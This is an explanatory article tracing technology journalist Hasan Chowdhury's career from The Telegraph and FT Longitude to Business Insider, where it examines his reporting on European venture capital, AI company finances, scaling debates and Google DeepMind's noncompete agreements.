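# Hasan Chowdhury's career in technology journalism, from The Telegraph to Business Insider

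## Training, The Telegraph and the move to Business Insider, 2018 to 2022

Hasan Chowdhury reported on technology for The Telegraph, a British newspaper, and then became a senior editor at Longitude, a Financial Times business that produces research and articles for corporate clients. In December 2021 he joined Business Insider, an American business news site then called Insider, where he first covered venture capital. He reported on artificial intelligence companies later.

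Most public information about Chowdhury's years before Insider comes from five sentences on Talking Biz News, a site that covers the business press. Roush (2021), in *Insider hires Chowdhury to cover venture capital*, listed a bachelor's degree from the University of Manchester, a master's degree from City University of London, two years as a technology reporter at The Telegraph, and the post at Longitude from October 2020. The notice appeared on November 25, 2021, and gave December 6 as his first day at Insider.

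Roush did not date the Telegraph job. Counting back two years from October 2020 suggests that Chowdhury started in about autumn 2018, but this assumes that Chowdhury went straight from the newspaper to Longitude and that "two years" is not a rounded figure. Roush also left out the subjects of the two degrees and the companies that Chowdhury covered at The Telegraph.

### Longitude and other writing

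Between The Telegraph and Business Insider, Chowdhury spent about 14 months at Longitude, where the work differs from news reporting more than the notice suggests. Roush called Longitude a Financial Times publication. The Financial Times' own recruitment advertisement, *Senior Editor, Longitude*, calls it a "specialist research and thought leadership division", and a second advertisement, on Qwoted, uses the phrase "thought leadership business". Thought leadership is a marketing term for reports and articles that a company publishes to show that it knows its field. For example, a bank might pay for a survey of finance directors and publish the results under its own name.

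According to the Financial Times advertisement, a senior editor at Longitude handles such a project from beginning to end. The editor designs a survey around the client's research objectives, looks for a story in the answers, interviews executives and specialists, writes the report and shorter articles, and presents the findings to the client. The editor also helps win new business by working on proposals and meeting prospective clients.

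Much of this work takes ordinary journalistic skill, and the advertisement accepts experience in journalism as a qualification. But a news reporter writes for readers about companies that have no say in the article, while a Longitude editor works with the paying company and is responsible for "client satisfaction" as well as accuracy. Neither advertisement is dated or describes the particular job Chowdhury took in 2020, so his duties may have been somewhat different. His clients and subjects there are not public. The Qwoted advertisement is for an editor specialising in financial services, with topics such as payments and asset management, which gives some idea of the range.

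A contributor biography on Spectra's *Author* page describes Chowdhury as "a journalist and writer for the Financial Times and New Statesman", the latter a British magazine of politics and culture. Spectra is a corporate publication run by the Japanese engineering group Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The biography is undated and lists no articles, so this work is hard to place in his career. It is also unclear whether the mention of the Financial Times refers to the job at Longitude or to separate work for the newspaper.

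### The venture capital beat

Insider hired Chowdhury to write about investors. Venture capital firms raise money from institutions and wealthy individuals and invest it in private companies, hoping to sell their shares at a profit when a company is bought or lists on a stock exchange. They invest in rounds, from seed rounds that help a company get started to much larger "growth" rounds that help a business with existing customers expand. A reporter on this beat follows which firms have raised money, how much, and what kind of company they plan to invest in.

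Four months after Chowdhury arrived, *Insider hires David to cover venture capital* (Roush, 2022) announced that Emilia David of Venture Capital Journal would join the same beat. Business Insider has also had a London team covering European startups and the companies that back them, according to a Talking Biz News item on the departure of the team's editor, Michael Cogley. Cogley had also come from The Telegraph.

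European venture capital was growing fast when Chowdhury began covering it. Fortune (2022), citing data from PitchBook, reported that the number of venture investments in Europe rose 19% in 2021, to 10,583, while their total value rose 120%, to €103 billion. By those figures, the average investment grew from a little over €5 million to almost €10 million. Much of the new money came from American firms and from pension and sovereign wealth funds in North America and Asia, and it went into later rounds. European startups could often find their first backers close to home but had to look abroad for larger sums.

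Chowdhury covered the venture capital firm Northzone in September 2022, when it raised a €1 billion fund, its largest so far. He reported that the firm, an early backer of the music service Spotify and the payments company Klarna, planned to put about 40% of the fund into later-stage companies. The fund was among the largest that any firm had raised for European startups that year, according to Silicon Republic's *Northzone raises €1bn fund to back European tech entrepreneurs* (2022).

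The 40% figure was useful because Northzone said only, in its announcement *We've raised €1bn* (2022), that it had set aside "a significant part" of the capital for growth-stage investments. The firm wanted to be able to stay with a company from the seed round until shortly before a stock market listing. A 40% share comes to about €400 million. Silicon Republic put the size of each investment at between $1 million and $40 million, and the euro and the dollar were then worth nearly the same, so the later-stage money would cover roughly ten investments at the top of that range. That is a serious commitment for one firm, but small compared with the €103 billion invested across Europe the year before. Some of it might also leave Europe, since Northzone said that it would look for companies in the United States as well.

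## Reporting on AI companies at Business Insider, 2023 to 2025

By the summer of 2024, Chowdhury was writing about AI and the large technology companies that fund much of it. Business Insider is not known to have announced a new beat for him, so the only evidence of the change is the dates and subjects of his articles.

Chowdhury may have begun reporting on AI companies for Business Insider in 2023. A news aggregator lists two articles from that year under Chowdhury's name, one on the launch of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which Musk announced in July, and one on the features OpenAI announced in September that let ChatGPT speak and respond to images. Aggregators sometimes credit articles to the wrong person, so both attributions still need to be checked against the articles' bylines.

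Chowdhury's work is better documented from July 2024 onward. Articles from this period appear under his name in the archive of Business Insider's Dutch edition, though the dates there may be slightly later than those of first publication. The Indian edition credited its copies of two July 2024 articles only to "Business Insider".

### Startups, spending and profits

The first of those two, from July 8, 2024, dealt with venture capital. Three days earlier, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm a16z, had published a political manifesto, *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024). In it, they called bad government policy the biggest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups.

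Chowdhury set out their case in Business Insider's *America must love Little Tech too* (2024). The two investors credited American power in the 20th century to industry, computers, free markets and military strength, and expected startups to do for the 21st century what Ford and Lockheed Martin had done for the 20th. They complained that regulators were using investigations and threats against growing industries such as AI, and were obstructing takeovers, which venture capital firms rely on to sell their shares. They also opposed taxes on unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. Under such a tax, a founder whose shares rose in value from $1 million to $10 million could owe tax on $9 million without having received any money.

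The article analysed a manifesto by the investors Andreessen and Horowitz. Chowdhury's main addition was what they stood to gain, since their firm had raised $7.2 billion that April to invest in startups. He questioned whether the manifesto was really about American power or about helping venture capitalists "further line their pockets". Despite the investors' financial interest, he accepted part of their argument, agreeing that AI had so far rewarded large companies much more than startups, partly because large companies had easier access to the money and computing power that language models need. Andreessen and Horowitz also blamed regulatory capture, in which established companies influence the rules in their own favour.

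On July 25 Chowdhury turned to the large companies in Business Insider's *The AI hype train is still running at full tilt* (2024). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had just reported revenue of $84.7 billion for April to June, up from $74.6 billion a year earlier. Capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centres, had almost doubled to $13 billion. But when an investor asked how the AI summaries in Google Search affected clicks and income, chief executive Sundar Pichai talked about quality and expanding to more countries. He also told investors that spending too little on AI was a much greater risk than spending too much. Alphabet's shares fell 5% the next day, but doubts about AI at Google explain only part of the drop, because technology shares in general were falling.

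The second half of the article compares startups' valuations with their revenue, which draws on the skills of Chowdhury's old beat. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, had raised $500 million at a valuation of about $5.5 billion. Chowdhury reported that its annualised revenue had reached $35 million in March. (Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.) He introduced the figure with "BI understands", a phrase that usually means the information came from an unnamed source. The revenue figure was the article's main piece of new reporting. Most of the rest was analysis of company results and of figures from other outlets, such as The Information's estimate that OpenAI could lose as much as $5 billion in 2024.

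By Chowdhury's figures, investors had valued Cohere at about 157 times its annualised revenue. That revenue had tripled in the first quarter of 2024, and if it tripled again in the second, the multiple would still be about 52. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, had a valuation of $1.5 billion and annualised revenue of about $30 million. Chowdhury gave this multiple as 30, but it is about 50.

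Such multiples can make sense if growth lasts. If a company is valued at 50 times its revenue and that revenue triples every year, the same valuation will be less than twice its revenue after three years. It is uncertain how many companies can keep growing that fast. Chowdhury quoted a forecast, cited by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, that generative AI revenue would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to more than $1 trillion in 2032, or about 38% a year. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, by contrast, had warned that most investments in AI would lose money.

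Revenue has since grown very fast. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026) that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. So startups can earn a lot from AI, which weakens the point in the Little Tech article that the rewards went mainly to large companies. But the July 25 article was about profit, and a company that takes in $50 billion still loses $10 billion if it spends $60 billion on computing and staff.

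By November 2025, OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to data centres and other infrastructure while reportedly making about $13 billion a year in revenue, according to Fortune (2025). That is more than 100 times its annual revenue, though OpenAI will spread the spending over many years. Goldman (2026), also in Fortune, put the combined capital expenditure of the four largest cloud and data centre companies at just over $200 billion in 2024 and close to $700 billion in 2026.

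Alphabet, at least, now has better results to show investors than it did in 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue at Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI services to other businesses, rose 82% to $24.8 billion. Its operating income more than tripled to $8.8 billion, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet lifts capex guide to $205bn as Google Cloud jumps 82%*. Alphabet also raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to as much as $205 billion, or about $51 billion a quarter, nearly four times the amount that worried investors in July 2024.

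Nobody outside the company can say exactly how much of the cloud profit comes from AI. Axios' *We still don't know how, or if, AI makes money* (2026) pointed out that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do not report separate sales or profits for their AI data centres. Gil Luria, a stock analyst, estimated in an interview with Fortune (2026) that Alphabet would earn $15 billion to $20 billion in 2026 directly from its computing buildout. That is less than a tenth of the highest spending figure. Alphabet is not necessarily losing the difference, because chips and buildings bought in one year bring in money for several more. Luria thought that investors were overreacting to the spending. Two years on, Chowdhury's question about returns has been partly answered for Google's cloud business, but not yet for the industry as a whole.

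### Slower progress and a billion users

That spending rests on the expectation that AI will keep improving. In November 2024 Chowdhury and three colleagues wrote about signs that improvement was slowing. The debate had started with a report by The Information on Orion, OpenAI's next large model. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, the improvement from GPT-4 to Orion was noticeably smaller than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Orion was not consistently better at programming. Bloomberg reported similar trouble with new models at Google and Anthropic, according to Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, remained publicly confident in bigger models.

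These reports mattered because AI companies had relied on scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power. If each increase in scale brought a smaller gain, the same progress would cost more and more.

Later results were strong evidence against a general slowdown. When FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, came out in the same month as the article, the leading models solved under 2% of it. Todd reported that models had reached 94% by September 2026. Still, the sources may have been right about Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Much of the progress since then has come from training models to reason at length before they answer. One way of improving models had slowed, and people took that as a sign about AI in general.

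In December 2024, Chowdhury wrote about OpenAI's target of 1 billion users. The Financial Times had already reported the target on November 30, from an interview with OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hopes Apple Partnership Can Mark 1 Billion Users* listed what OpenAI was counting on for growth, including AI agents, its own search engine and the addition of ChatGPT to Apple products. ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users at the time.

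OpenAI passed the target, though probably later than it had hoped. It reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so it would have needed very fast growth in the final quarter to reach a billion by the end of that year. By November 2, 2026, it had 1.2 billion, according to Sacra, nearly five times as many as when Chowdhury wrote. Most people use the free version of ChatGPT, so user growth brings smaller and less certain revenue growth.

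### Nvidia and DeepSeek

In February 2025, Chowdhury and Emma Cosgrove wrote a preview of quarterly results from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had made a competitive chatbot with what it said were far fewer chips, and investors were wondering whether AI companies had been buying more hardware than they needed.

Cheaper AI can reduce the demand for chips or increase it. Suppose each chatbot answer takes a tenth of the computing power it did before. Demand falls by 90% if people ask the same number of questions, but doubles if they ask twenty times as many because answers are cheaper and more useful.

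Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected demand to rise. McKenna (2025) reported that the company had record revenue of $130.5 billion for the year and that Huang called demand for Blackwell, its newest chips, "extraordinary" (*Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings*). On March 18, Huang told a conference that Nvidia was in a good position as customers moved from training models to getting detailed answers from them. But the shares fell 3.4% that day, Nellis and Cherney reported for Reuters (*Nvidia CEO Huang says chipmaker well positioned for shift in AI*).

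So far Huang has been right about the direction. Capital expenditure at the four largest buyers has more than tripled since 2024, according to Goldman. Some of that money pays for land, buildings, power and other makers' chips, but the spending shows no sign of the fall in demand that investors feared.

In March 2025 Chowdhury wrote about the skills people need when AI helps them write software. The next article, also about work at AI companies, contained much more original reporting.

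### Google DeepMind's noncompete rules

In early April 2025, Chowdhury and Hugh Langley reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was using long noncompete agreements to keep some of its British staff from joining rivals. This article is the clearest case of new reporting among those from these years.

A noncompete is a term in an employment contract that bars people from working for a competitor for a fixed time after they leave. A researcher bound only by a confidentiality clause can join a rival immediately, as long as they don't reveal the former employer's secrets. A noncompete blocks the move for that period, so the former employer doesn't have to prove that anyone passed on a secret.

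California, where Google has its headquarters, enforces almost no noncompetes against employees. English courts will enforce one if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no wider or longer than reasonably necessary. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Google can restrict researchers there in ways it could not restrict colleagues doing the same work in California.

Noncompetes for some UK staff lasted up to 12 months, according to a passage from the report in Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Has a Weapon in the AI Talent Wars*. The passage cites four former employees with direct knowledge of the matter, who asked for anonymity because they did not have permission to share these details with the press. Fortune (2025) gave the range as six to 12 months, and TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* described a full year of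 paid "garden leave" for some senior researchers. An employee on garden leave is still under contract and receives a salary but does no work, while a noncompete applies after the job has ended. Both delay a researcher's move to a competitor such as OpenAI.

Besides the problem of pay, the person leaving may struggle to find a new employer. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked Business Insider, adding that a year is "forever in AI". A rival has to hold a position open without knowing what it will be working on by then, and the researcher returns with knowledge that is a year old. Google wants that knowledge to lose value. Plans for its Gemini models are worth a lot to a competitor this month and much less in twelve months, so a year's salary can be a cheap way to protect them. The clause may also keep people at Google by discouraging them from looking for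 another job.

Accounts from four people with direct knowledge are good evidence that such agreements existed and of how long they lasted, since employees usually know what is in their own contracts. They are weaker evidence of how common the agreements were, because all four had left the company, and people who have served out a long restriction are more likely than others to talk to a reporter about it. The report says only that "some" staff had these agreements, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

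The story also had some public support. In March, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on social media that DeepMind staff were getting in touch in despair over their noncompetes. De Freitas had a professional interest, since Microsoft competes with Google for researchers, but the post came before the article and under a real name. Chowdhury and Langley added details from people who had worked under the rules. Google told Business Insider that it used noncompetes "selectively".

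The story spread quickly, reaching the technology discussion site Slashdot by April 9. Fortune was still repeating the terms in June, with the word "reportedly". Repeating the report brought it more readers but did not verify it. A later Irish Times article, *The career costs of non-competes*, discussed more broadly the clauses that keep workers from moving to a rival.

Noncompetes did not stop people from leaving DeepMind. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, announced that he was moving from DeepMind to OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team from the startup Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) published data from the research firm Zeki showing that DeepMind was adding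 about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki's 2025 ratio was 3 for Meta, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

So at least 60% of those who left joined three direct competitors. This does not show that the noncompetes failed, because they only delay a move, and someone who sat out a year before joining Anthropic would still be counted. The figures also cover the whole lab, while Chowdhury and Langley's report was about staff in the UK. And a ratio of hires to departures can fall because a company hires fewer people, even if no more of them leave. Zeki's researchers suggested another cause, that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. That would matter to scientists who care about credit for their work, and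 a noncompete would not make them want to stay.

### After April 2025

Chowdhury's latest known byline at Business Insider is from April 4, 2025. No departure notice or new job announcement has been found, so it is uncertain whether Chowdhury still works there.

Stephen Council, whom Business Insider later hired to cover AI, does not appear to have been a replacement for Chowdhury. *Business Insider hires two reporters to cover AI, emerging tech* (Roush, 2026) includes a staff memo announcing that, from May 4, 2026, Council would cover companies that make large language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and Rya Jetha would cover robotics, both on the San Francisco team. In the memo, editors called the hires an investment in AI coverage and did not mention Chowdhury or any vacancy. Business Insider had put more than one reporter on a subject before, when Emilia David joined Chowdhury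 on the venture capital beat in 2022. Council was also due to start 13 months after Chowdhury's last known byline, a long time to leave OpenAI uncovered if he was filling a vacancy.
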